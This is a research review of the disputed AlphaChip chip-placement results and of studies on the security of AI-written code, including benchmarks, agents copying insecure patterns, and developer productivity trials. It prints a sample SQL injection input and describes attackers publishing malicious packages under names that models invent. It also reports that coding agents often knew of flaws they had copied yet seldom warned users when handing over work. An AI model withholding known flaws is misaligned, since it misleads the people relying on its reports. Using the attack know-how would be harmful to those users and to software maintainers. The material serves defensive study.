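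### The first re-evaluations

A second group at Google, working with outside researchers, strengthened the simulated annealing program and reported in a 2022 paper that it beat AlphaChip. Google didn't approve the paper for publication. An internal committee concluded that the experiments didn't support the paper's claims.

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, then published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). Google had released code for its method in January 2022, but it supplied two important functions, including the one that calculates the score, only as compiled programs. The group worked out what these functions did and rewrote them. It also had no access to Google's pre-training data or simulated annealing code. Because it did not have the TPU sections either, it tested public circuits. A commercial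 tool from Cadence gave the best layouts, followed by simulated annealing and then Google's code.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the two studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and concluded that AlphaChip hadn't improved on existing methods. He also pointed out that Google hadn't disclosed basic facts about the test circuits, such as the number and sizes of their macros, or the experience of the engineers AlphaChip beat. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected that Markov co-wrote one of the two studies without saying so and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. These complaints about disclosure are fair, but they don't affect the San Diego measurements.

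### Google's objections and the new tests

Goldie and colleagues also object that the San Diego group didn't run the method that *Nature* published. The group answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

The 2023 tests used no pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing a Go program that has never seen a game. They say that on Ariane, a public processor design, AlphaChip needed 48 hours of training from scratch to approach what a pre-trained version achieved in six hours. Markov replies that Google hadn't released a pre-trained model at the time, and that Google's instructions said pre-training wasn't needed to reproduce the results. Google released one in 2024, and Cheng and colleagues used it in the new tests. On Ariane, the pre-trained model took about as long to reach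 a good layout as training from scratch did. It was more useful on larger circuits, where training from scratch sometimes failed completely.

**Computing power.** The 2023 tests used 26 programs to collect training examples, compared with Google's 512, and half as many graphics processors as Google. The new tests used 256 collectors. Cheng and colleagues kept the number of graphics processors at eight because a later Google paper recommended that set-up, and they say more collectors would mainly save time. On the version of Ariane that Google released, their pre-trained run scored 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's reference run, which is good evidence that they were running the code properly.

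Goldie and colleagues argue that training was unfinished in 2023, pointing to training curves that were still changing when the runs stopped. In the new tests, Cheng and colleagues trained for twice as long as recommended and reran failed attempts on the larger circuits. They also found that one run could succeed and another fail with the same circuit, machine and random seed.

**Chip technology.** The 2023 circuits used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing technologies, much older than those in Google's chips, and crowding affects wiring differently in newer ones. The new study added 7-nanometre versions. One set came from Google's own Ariane file, which the group also enlarged to two and four times its size. Simulated annealing beat pre-trained AlphaChip on all three sizes, with 12% to 14% less estimated wire. These files lacked the timing information needed for a complete test,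 so the group also converted its three public circuits to an academic 7-nanometre technology. Here are the results for the largest of them, which has 324 macros:

| Method | AlphaChip's proxy cost | Wirelength (m) | Power (W) | Total delay (ns) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.063 | 27.2 | 1.40 | 629 | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 | 1.40 | 941 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | 1.39 | 820 | 0.6 |
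| Cadence's tool | 1.541 | 23.3 | 1.34 | 225 | 1.1 |
| Human expert | 1.614 | 24.6 | 1.35 | 193 | under 12 |

Proxy cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column. AlphaChip had the best proxy cost but the longest wires. The human expert had the worst proxy cost and the smallest total delay.

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on nine combinations of three circuits and three technologies. Cadence's tool used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in all nine, and simulated annealing used less in seven. Timing was closer. AlphaChip had a smaller total delay than simulated annealing in five of the nine according to the paper's table, although the text gives the number as six. An unlucky run doesn't explain the wirelength gap, because on the 7-nanometre Ariane all nine runs of AlphaChip trained from scratch used more wire than any of the ten simulated annealing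 runs.

Goldie and colleagues call the comparison with commercial software unfair because the software came out years after their method and may have built on it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried Cadence's 2019 version on Ariane. Its layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's but had a larger total delay.

The new tests support Google on the role of component positions taken from a commercial tool. AlphaChip's preparation step used these positions, which the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned, and in 2023 the San Diego group found that they shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues tested a TPU section without them and saw no loss of quality. When the San Diego group repeated its own experiment with the newer code, it also found little difference.

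### A better score or a better chip

The table also suggests that AlphaChip may be optimising the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares two rankings of the same layouts. Without ties, the share of pairs of layouts on which the rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2, so τ is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none.

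For 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, Kendall's τ between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.402, so the layout with the lower proxy cost also had the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total delay, τ was 0.090, which corresponds to agreement in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies can still be useful, since language models learn from the noisy task of predicting the next word. They also criticise an earlier version of this analysis for including only layouts with a low proxy cost. The criticism is reasonable, because a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrow range. But an optimiser spends the later part of its run choosing among layouts that already score well, and in that range the proxy cost was almost no help in predicting timing. More training or a better search can't fix this, because either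 would only lower the proxy cost.

AlphaChip also receives its reward only after placing the last macro, so it needs many attempts to learn which placements helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies this weakness and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts. A reward learned this way could capture considerations that the reward formula omits, such as power delivery.

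### *Nature*'s investigation and addendum

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question. A commentary that had introduced the paper in the same issue was retracted by its author. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal finished its investigation in April 2024, and an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. On the same day, Google released the pre-trained model and announced the name AlphaChip (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*).

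The addendum described the method in more detail and included results for one more TPU section. Markov says it resolved none of the main concerns, because the new section was also secret and Google released the model without its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a test circuit was in that data.

Markov also alleges misconduct by the original authors, which they deny. A former Google employee alleged fraud in a lawsuit, but Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted having no evidence for the suspicion. *Nature*'s decision is some evidence against misconduct, but it doesn't establish how AlphaChip compares with other tools, because the journal didn't publish an independent test.

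### Does it work, is it better, and can outsiders confirm it?

AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough to manufacture. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium and seven in Google's Axion processors. They also say that MediaTek, another chip company, has extended the method. Markov suggests that Google may have used it on less critical sections out of loyalty to its own product. Goldie and colleagues answer that the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and that its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. Even if Markov is right, the layouts were still good enough to use. The San Diego tests also produced complete layouts, although some training runs failed.

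The evidence that AlphaChip beats the alternatives is much weaker. On public circuits, the best evidence is against this claim, especially when computing time is taken into account. For one 45-nanometre circuit, Cheng and colleagues put the computing time at about 21,500 processor-hours for pre-trained AlphaChip, 900 for simulated annealing and less than three for Cadence's tool.

AlphaChip may still do better on Google's own chips, which resemble its training data. Goldie and colleagues describe a May 2020 study in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU sections without knowing what had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. The study was well designed, but Google ran it and says its software licences forbid publishing the full comparison. The commercial tools have also changed since 2020, so the study is weak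 evidence about which is better now.

Outsiders can't confirm the original result because the comparison with engineers depends on five secret circuits. They can run the released code, and on Ariane they have matched Google's score. Another team at Google replicated the results before the code's release, which makes a simple programming error less likely, but that team had access to material outsiders lack. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by others.

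### Judging design tools on private chips

Chip companies have good reasons to keep their designs secret. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that this is why the field has public benchmarks, which let companies test whatever they like in private and then compare results on circuits everyone can see. *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that Google didn't provide such results when the magazine asked for them in 2024.

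An earlier Google paper, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), compared an improved version of the company's method with academic programs on public circuits. Goldie and colleagues cite this work in their defence, but Markov notes that circuits in the set it used have only a few macros each, so they hardly test the task AlphaChip was built for.

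A tool could do badly on public circuits and well on a modern chip because, according to Goldie and colleagues, fully open designs typically use technologies of 28 nanometres or older. The San Diego group also had to protect the manufacturer's secrets, so it published its 12-nanometre results only as ratios. Goldie and colleagues say it didn't share some of the 45-nanometre circuit files they asked for. The group has since put its test data and scripts online.

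A chip company could allow an independent test and still keep its designs secret. Outside engineers could repeat Google's blind study on the company's premises, with current tools and equal computing budgets, and publish only the rankings. The same test would suit the newer design agents that EDA vendors sell. A manufactured chip is good evidence that a tool's layouts are usable, but until someone runs such a test, it will be unclear whether a cheaper tool would have done as well.

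## Experiments on the security of generated code

Programs that pass a benchmark's tests can still contain vulnerabilities, so researchers test security separately. They give a model a task that has both safe and unsafe solutions, usually without mentioning security, and check which kind it writes.

### A safe and an unsafe database query

Suppose staff at a shop look up customers' email addresses by typing a name into a web page. The program behind the page puts the name into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. This version, in Python, is unsafe:

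```
db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If someone types Garcia, the database returns Garcia's address. But if someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition becomes "the name is x, or 1 equals 1". That is true for every customer, so the attacker gets every address. This is SQL injection. The safe version sends the command and the name separately:

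```
db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database now treats whatever the user types as a name, however odd it looks.

Both versions pass a functional test that looks up Garcia. Looking up O'Brien would make the unsafe version fail because of the apostrophe, but the tester might not think to try it. An experimenter therefore adds a security test, which is usually one of two kinds. A prepared attack runs the program, sends it the malicious input and checks whether any addresses leak. A static scanner reads the code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as text from a web form going straight into a database command.

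The functional tests are still necessary, because a program that refuses every request is secure but useless. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed for each of its tasks that such a program fails the functional tests. The most informative result is the share of programs that are both correct and secure.

### Attacks compared with scanners

If an attack succeeds, the program almost certainly has the flaw, whereas a scanner often flags code that is harmless in context. But an attack tests only for the weakness it targets, while a scanner's general rules cover many others, so a scanner would usually report more flaws over a whole program.

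Attacks can find more flaws than scanners when both look for the same type of weakness. Yu and colleagues ran both on 28,984 programs that had passed their functional tests, and limited the scanners to the type of weakness that each attack targeted. The attacks succeeded against 21,945 programs, or 76%. The scanners missed 40% of these, for example when a bounds check was off by one. They also flagged 27% of the programs that withstood the attack, though some of those may have real flaws that the attack didn't trigger.

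The share of generated code found insecure depends on the attacks used to test it. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has models write the server side of web applications and then runs attacks written by experts. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same applications, and these marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the expert-written attacks did. False alarms probably do not explain the increase, because the researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one unsound. They left out tests that try to exhaust a program's memory or computing time, because in both sets these often penalised behaviour that the task did not specify.

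A security score based on attacks is an upper limit, because better attacks can break programs that withstood the first ones. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the attack for each of 40 tasks, and the variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original attack.

### From Copilot to current agents

The best-known early experiment, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as the programmer types. The researchers chose situations where a known weakness could occur, and roughly 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. Later papers such as *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) still cite this figure, but it does not estimate how often generated code is vulnerable in general, and the model tested is long out of date.

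When BaxBench appeared in early 2025, the best model wrote correct code for 62% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better later that year. But on AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications built by von Arx and colleagues, the same model's share of secure programs was far lower. The drop has at least two causes: the new applications are larger on average, and the attacks are more thorough.

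Two benchmarks from late 2026 use real projects. To build LSCBench, Wu, Ge and colleagues (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities and deleted the code that contained them. Agents had to fill in the missing functions, rewrite whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. Yu and colleagues' CASE-Bench has 145 tasks based on entries in CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. In its basic setting, a model sees only the file it has to complete.

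| Benchmark | Result for | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 36% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |
| CASE-Bench | average of six models | 56.9% | 12.6% |

Fable 5 had the highest secure score of the six agents on LSCBench. The others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%, although most also wrote working code about 90% of the time.

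Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes spread over several files in large projects, so their results don't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable. Every task also comes from a place where the original code had the flaw, so the original programmers would score zero. These benchmarks are useful for comparing models and remedies, but they don't show whether models write less secure code than people do, or how often such flaws reach released software.

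A further caveat to the CASE-Bench score is that the researchers judged the security requirement to follow from the instructions and the visible file in only 38 of the 145 tasks. In 99 others, a programmer would have needed to see code elsewhere in the project to infer the requirement, and in the remaining eight even that wouldn't have been enough.

### Which flaws remain

On LSCBench, agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is usually a check next to the code in question. Pooled over the six agents, 34.3% of attempts at these tasks were correct and secure, compared with 18.3% for access control (deciding who may do what). The rate was 2.4% for tasks where an attacker could make the server contact an address it shouldn't, and 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal information it should withhold. Wu and colleagues argue that a good agent includes a bounds check as part of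 writing code well, whereas writing a rule about which data to withhold requires thinking about how people will use and attack the finished system.

One example is a service that imports archives of files written in YAML, a text format for structured data. The standard parser lets a file specify which program objects to create, so an attacker can upload a file that creates dangerous ones. Kimi-K3 used that parser. It tested carefully for accidental faults, writing 33 checks of its own and fixing a bug with corrupt archives, but it did not test for attacks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the parser and passed all the tests.

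Agents can also reproduce a flaw from memory. In an audit of 120 failed attempts, the researchers found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability. Leaked answers normally raise a benchmark score, as with SWE-bench, but here the code a model remembers may contain the flaw it is supposed to avoid.

### Veracode's 56%

The most widely publicised figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average security pass rate of 56%, almost the same as the 55% in the company's first report. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Larger models did little better than small ones, and coding models did no better than general ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

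The 80 tasks cover four languages and four types of weakness, with five tasks for each combination. Each task is a single function with part of its body missing. The model fills the gap without instructions about security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The tests don't run the code, so a function that compiles but does the wrong thing can still pass.

The average hides an enormous difference between the weaknesses. Over all the models Veracode has tested, these are the mean pass rates:

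| Weakness | Secure |
|---|---|
| Outdated or weak encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another user's browser) | 15% |
| Log injection (an attacker inserts false entries in a log) | 12% |

With only the first two types of flaw, the overall figure would have been around 85%, and with only the last two, around 14%. The 56% therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks. Veracode explains the gap by saying that separating the command from the data is always the safer way to write a query, so a model can learn it as a habit. To prevent the other two flaws, a model has to know whether text came from a user, and a single function often doesn't show that. A cautious programmer might clean the text anyway. An agent with access to the whole project would have more information about where the text came from.

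Veracode's claim that security has stalled fits its own tests better than it fits BaxBench. In BaxBench, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs on average in early 2025, but only about a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Veracode also has an interest in alarming figures, since its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends several types of product that it sells. Still, the report discloses its method clearly, and the models did too badly on cross-site scripting and log injection for the results to be dismissed.

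### Flaws that spread from existing code

Agents read a project's existing files before they write new ones, and they tend to imitate them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those files are insecure. They gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

The first experiment used 24 web applications from AutoBaxBench, each in four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. In some runs the project already contained up to five other applications. The new application didn't depend on them, and the instructions didn't mention them. The researchers prepared two working versions of each other application, one with its vulnerabilities fixed and one with them left in. They also ran every task with no other applications in the project.

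Insecure neighbours cut the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, ranging from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effects were small and inconsistent when the neighbours' vulnerabilities were of types that couldn't occur in the new application, so agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become less careful overall.

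The second experiment used 20 known memory-safety flaws in five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed the code where each flaw had been and asked agents to write it again from a short description. Each task used two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere was mostly safe and one in which it was mostly unsafe.

One of these tasks came from OpenSC, which handles smart cards. The agent had to write code that appends a two-byte identifier to a file path, and another file did nearly the same thing for a different card. GPT-5.6 Sol checked that the path had room for the extra bytes when the other file did so. After the researchers removed the check from that file, the agent omitted it from its own code, and the attack worked.

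Across five agents, the secure share was 35.4 points lower on average with unsafe code nearby than with safe code. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points, with the largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose secure share fell from 91% to 42%. In the first experiment, the comparable gap between secure and insecure neighbours was 7.8 points. The effect in C and C++ is much larger, probably because those agents had to study the surrounding code to do the task at all. The 3.4-point figure from the first experiment isn't comparable because it used a baseline with no neighbours.

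The 35.4-point gap probably overstates the effect in an ordinary project, because the researchers chose flaws that had similar code elsewhere in the project. The sample was also small, with 20 cases from five projects, and the functional check was weak because the code only had to build. But none of this explains the gap itself, since the task and the attack were identical in both versions.

Instructions changed the size of the effect. When the prompt told agents to follow the project's existing style, as many real instructions do, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled to 9.0 points, and the C and C++ gaps widened to 39–55 points. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code returned Opus 5 to its level without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, so agents apparently relied less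 on existing code overall rather than picking out the good parts.

In the C and C++ tasks, gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points remained after either this warning or a general reminder to follow good security practice. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run when the nearby code was safe, but in only 68% of runs when it was unsafe.

The agents could often identify the flaw when asked, but they rarely volunteered a warning when they handed over the work. The researchers asked the agent that wrote each program that had reproduced the vulnerability whether the program contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents cited another place in the project with a similar flaw in 76.5% of their answers. Opus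 5.5 volunteered a warning for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three never did.

This makes a separate review step look promising, but the 69.9% doesn't measure how well one would work. The researchers asked the question only about programs that had the flaw, so the rate of false alarms on sound code is unknown. They also didn't test whether the agents would have fixed the flaws they found.

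They also worry that each copied flaw could become a model for the next, making a project steadily worse. That is plausible, but the experiments covered only one round of changes. A well-kept project could instead steadily improve, since agents also copied safe patterns.

### How much the remedies help

The cheapest remedy is to ask. Wu and colleagues repeated LSCBench with one extra sentence, which told the agent to make the code secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities:

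| Model | Correct, without → with reminder | Correct and secure, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the four models, a one-sentence reminder greatly improved security with almost no loss of working code. Evidently these models can write more secure code than they do by default. But the code for most tasks was still insecure, and the reminder hardly helped the models withhold information or restrict which addresses a server may contact.

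On CASE-Bench, a general security instruction added only 1.3 points. Those models answered in one go without tools, whereas Wu's agents could explore the project and run their code. A reminder also can't supply a rule that appears only in a file the model hasn't seen. Yu and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the model receives more of the project. These are averages over six models:

| What the model received | Correct | Correct and secure |
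|---|---|---|
| Only the file to complete | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| The file and a security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| As much of the project as fits in 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Code that Claude Code selected as relevant | 63.8% | 16.3% |
| Similar code and general security advice | 58.8% | 16.8% |
| The path from untrusted input to the risky operation, with the checks along it | 61.2% | 18.1% |
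| The relevant safeguards and attack path, as marked by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Supplying more code made programs work more often but didn't make them more secure. Tracing the path of untrusted input was the only automatic method with a statistically significant gain, 5.5 points. The result in the last row suggests how much a better search could achieve, but the method isn't practical because experts had to find the right code first. *RealSec-bench* (2026) had earlier tested retrieval, which, according to Yu and colleagues, also improved correctness more than security.

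In one case from OpenEMR, a medical records system, the model had to write the code that changes a patient's record, but the rule about which staff may do this appeared only on a different page of the program. When models were given just the one file, none of the 18 attempts was secure. With general security advice, only one of 18 succeeded. Models checked that the user had logged in, which doesn't stop an attacker with an ordinary account, or demanded administrator rights, which locked out legitimate clinicians. Tracing the input found the rule, and six attempts succeeded. With the experts' selection, 12 did. Even when given the rule, models sometimes checked the permission after the program had already processed the request.

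Coding agents can search a project for such rules, but they rarely do. Yu and colleagues classified only 9% of the agents' searches as security-related. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs, and in 41% of those runs they didn't use it. The code was secure in 34.5% of runs where the agent found and used the safeguard, compared with 12.7% of runs where it never saw the safeguard. Some of that difference may be because the agents found and used safeguards more often on easier tasks.

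Taking more steps doesn't seem to make agents' code more secure. On LSCBench, Fable 5 secured the most tasks with the fewest steps, while three other models took about twice as many steps. Using several models seems more promising. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced a secure program, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. As with pass@k, though, the benefit depends on a reliable way to pick out the secure program.

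### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Code written by a model sometimes uses a package that has a plausible name but does not exist, so the installation fails. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under one of them. The next time a model suggests that name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

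In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Those models are now several generations old, so the rates aren't a guide to current agents.

LSCBench and the study by Sun and colleagues can't fill that gap, because their agents worked without network access and with the necessary packages already in place. An agent with access to the registry can check that a package exists. This catches a name that nobody has taken, but it fails in the dangerous case, where an attacker has already published a package under that name. Restricting installation to a list of packages the team has approved works in both cases, as long as the agent can't add to the list.

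### Security flaws in circuit code

RTL code can have vulnerabilities too, and an ordinary simulation can miss them just as a functional test can miss SQL injection. Suppose a chip stores a secret key, and a one-bit register called "lock" controls whether other parts of the chip can read it. The designer has to specify the lock's value at power-on. If the RTL leaves this out, the manufactured chip may start unlocked, and an attacker could then read the key before the software sets the lock. A test that sets the lock and then confirms that the key is unreadable will still pass.

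Pearce and colleagues included 18 Verilog scenarios in their Copilot experiment, and about 28% of the 198 resulting designs were vulnerable. That was lower than the rate for software, but the tasks were different and the sample was small. The result is also no better a guide to current models than the 40% figure. Scores on VerilogEval and CVDP don't measure security, because their tests only check whether a circuit works as intended.

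Formal verification is a better check than a prepared attack for a flaw like the unlocked key. A model checker can examine every starting value of the lock to check that nothing outside the secure part of the chip ever reads the key unless the software has deliberately unlocked it, but someone has to think of specifying that property before tape-out.

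## Trials and surveys of the people who use and review AI-written code

A test of a model alone leaves out the programmer, who may notice an insecure line and fix it, or may trust the code and skip a check. Researchers can find out which happens by having some people program with AI and others without it, then comparing their code.

### Two security trials from 2022

Two early trials seemed to give conflicting results on whether AI makes people's code less secure. Both used OpenAI models that are long out of date, so they provide little evidence about current agents, but the reasons for the conflict still matter.

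In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. On four of the five tasks, the people with the assistant wrote secure code less often. When the task was to add a student to an SQL database, 12 of the 33 answers written with AI allowed SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 written without it. Yet on every task, the people with AI were on average more confident that their code was secure.

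The group without AI was very small. Perry and colleagues also pooled the five tasks and adjusted for each person's experience and security training. If the assistant made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056), which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half of them received AI suggestions as they typed. A small trial can miss a real difference, so the researchers used a test from medicine that checks whether a side effect stays within a set limit. Their limit was a 10% rise in severe flaws per line of code. Among functions that compiled, the assisted group was within the limit (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, the result fell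 just short of significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged fewer severe flaws per line than the other group.

Counting flaws per line favours people who write longer code, and the assisted students averaged 281 lines, compared with 248 for the others. The number of severe flaws per function was slightly higher for the assisted students (2.21 compared with 2.09). Their total was much higher, 451 compared with 290, mainly because they finished 204 functions that compiled and the others finished 139. A company in the same position would get more features and also have more vulnerabilities to find.

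The tasks also differed. Most of Perry's tasks required specific knowledge, such as which library is safe for signing messages, and the assistant often supplied an answer that worked but wasn't secure. The shopping-list task mostly required careful memory handling, which the students found difficult with or without help. In the assisted group, people typed 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the model's code was about as buggy as their own. Perry's single C task was also inconclusive, so the two trials' results are consistent where their tasks overlap.

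### How much time AI saves

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The researchers then estimated the effect as

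S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so one that would take 100 minutes without it took about 119. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, an error of 39 percentage points.

The slowdown itself is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44% had used Cursor before. They also knew their projects very well, so the AI probably had less to contribute.

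METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

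Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has two of them, and eight others that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40, or by 50%. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

A reanalysis of the data supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% time saving over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Most of the missing tasks were of that kind, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the second experiment can't show how large the speedup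 now is.

### The next programmer

Time saved by using AI to write code could be lost later if that code is harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two stages with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

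The second group took about as long with the AI-assisted programs as with the others, and their own code was of similar quality. In the first stage, the AI users finished in 30.7% less time at the median, whereas Becker found a slowdown. But they were adding a specified feature to an application the researchers supplied, not working on large projects they knew well.

The lead researcher works at CodeScene, and the trial used the company's code-quality score as one of its measures. The bigger limitation is that the trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Programmers who accept suggestions a few lines at a time still read most of the program, but an agent can write a whole feature without anyone reading it closely. Borg and colleagues recommend studying whether using agents this way leads to bloated code and leaves developers unable to understand their own systems.

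### What reviewers catch

The participants in the 2022 security trials were also the first reviewers of the AI's suggestions, and they let many faults through. In the shopping-list trial, 36% of the assisted group's bugs came from the model. More than half of those were in suggestions the student had then edited, so people often changed faulty code without removing the fault. In Perry's trial, 87% of the secure answers had needed substantial edits. Participants who gave secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who gave insecure ones.

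Colleagues sometimes catch faults that the author and the tests miss. TechTarget's *Vibe slop in coding* describes a case at Commvault, a data-protection company, where AI-written code bypassed the existing login checks. The code passed initial testing, but a security review found the problem within a day or two. We can't tell from one case how many other faults the same reviewers missed.

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the faults are, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments that tested AI reviewers this way. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug in each function. The first set contained textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. With less obvious bugs and helpful descriptions removed, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function.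 A panel of four reviewers from three model families showed the same range, with some differences between families.

The reviewers did well when the code itself contained a clue, but failed when it looked sound and was wrong only because of an unwritten convention. Five functions are too few to estimate how many bugs AI reviewers catch in ordinary work, but one of TechTarget's cases fits the pattern. At a company called Pearl, a change cut certain experts' sales leads from five a day to two. An AI reviewer pointed out naming problems and possible timing errors, then approved the change. Pearl had guaranteed five a day by contract, but the reviewer didn't have that information. A human reviewer who had never seen the contract could easily have made the same mistake.

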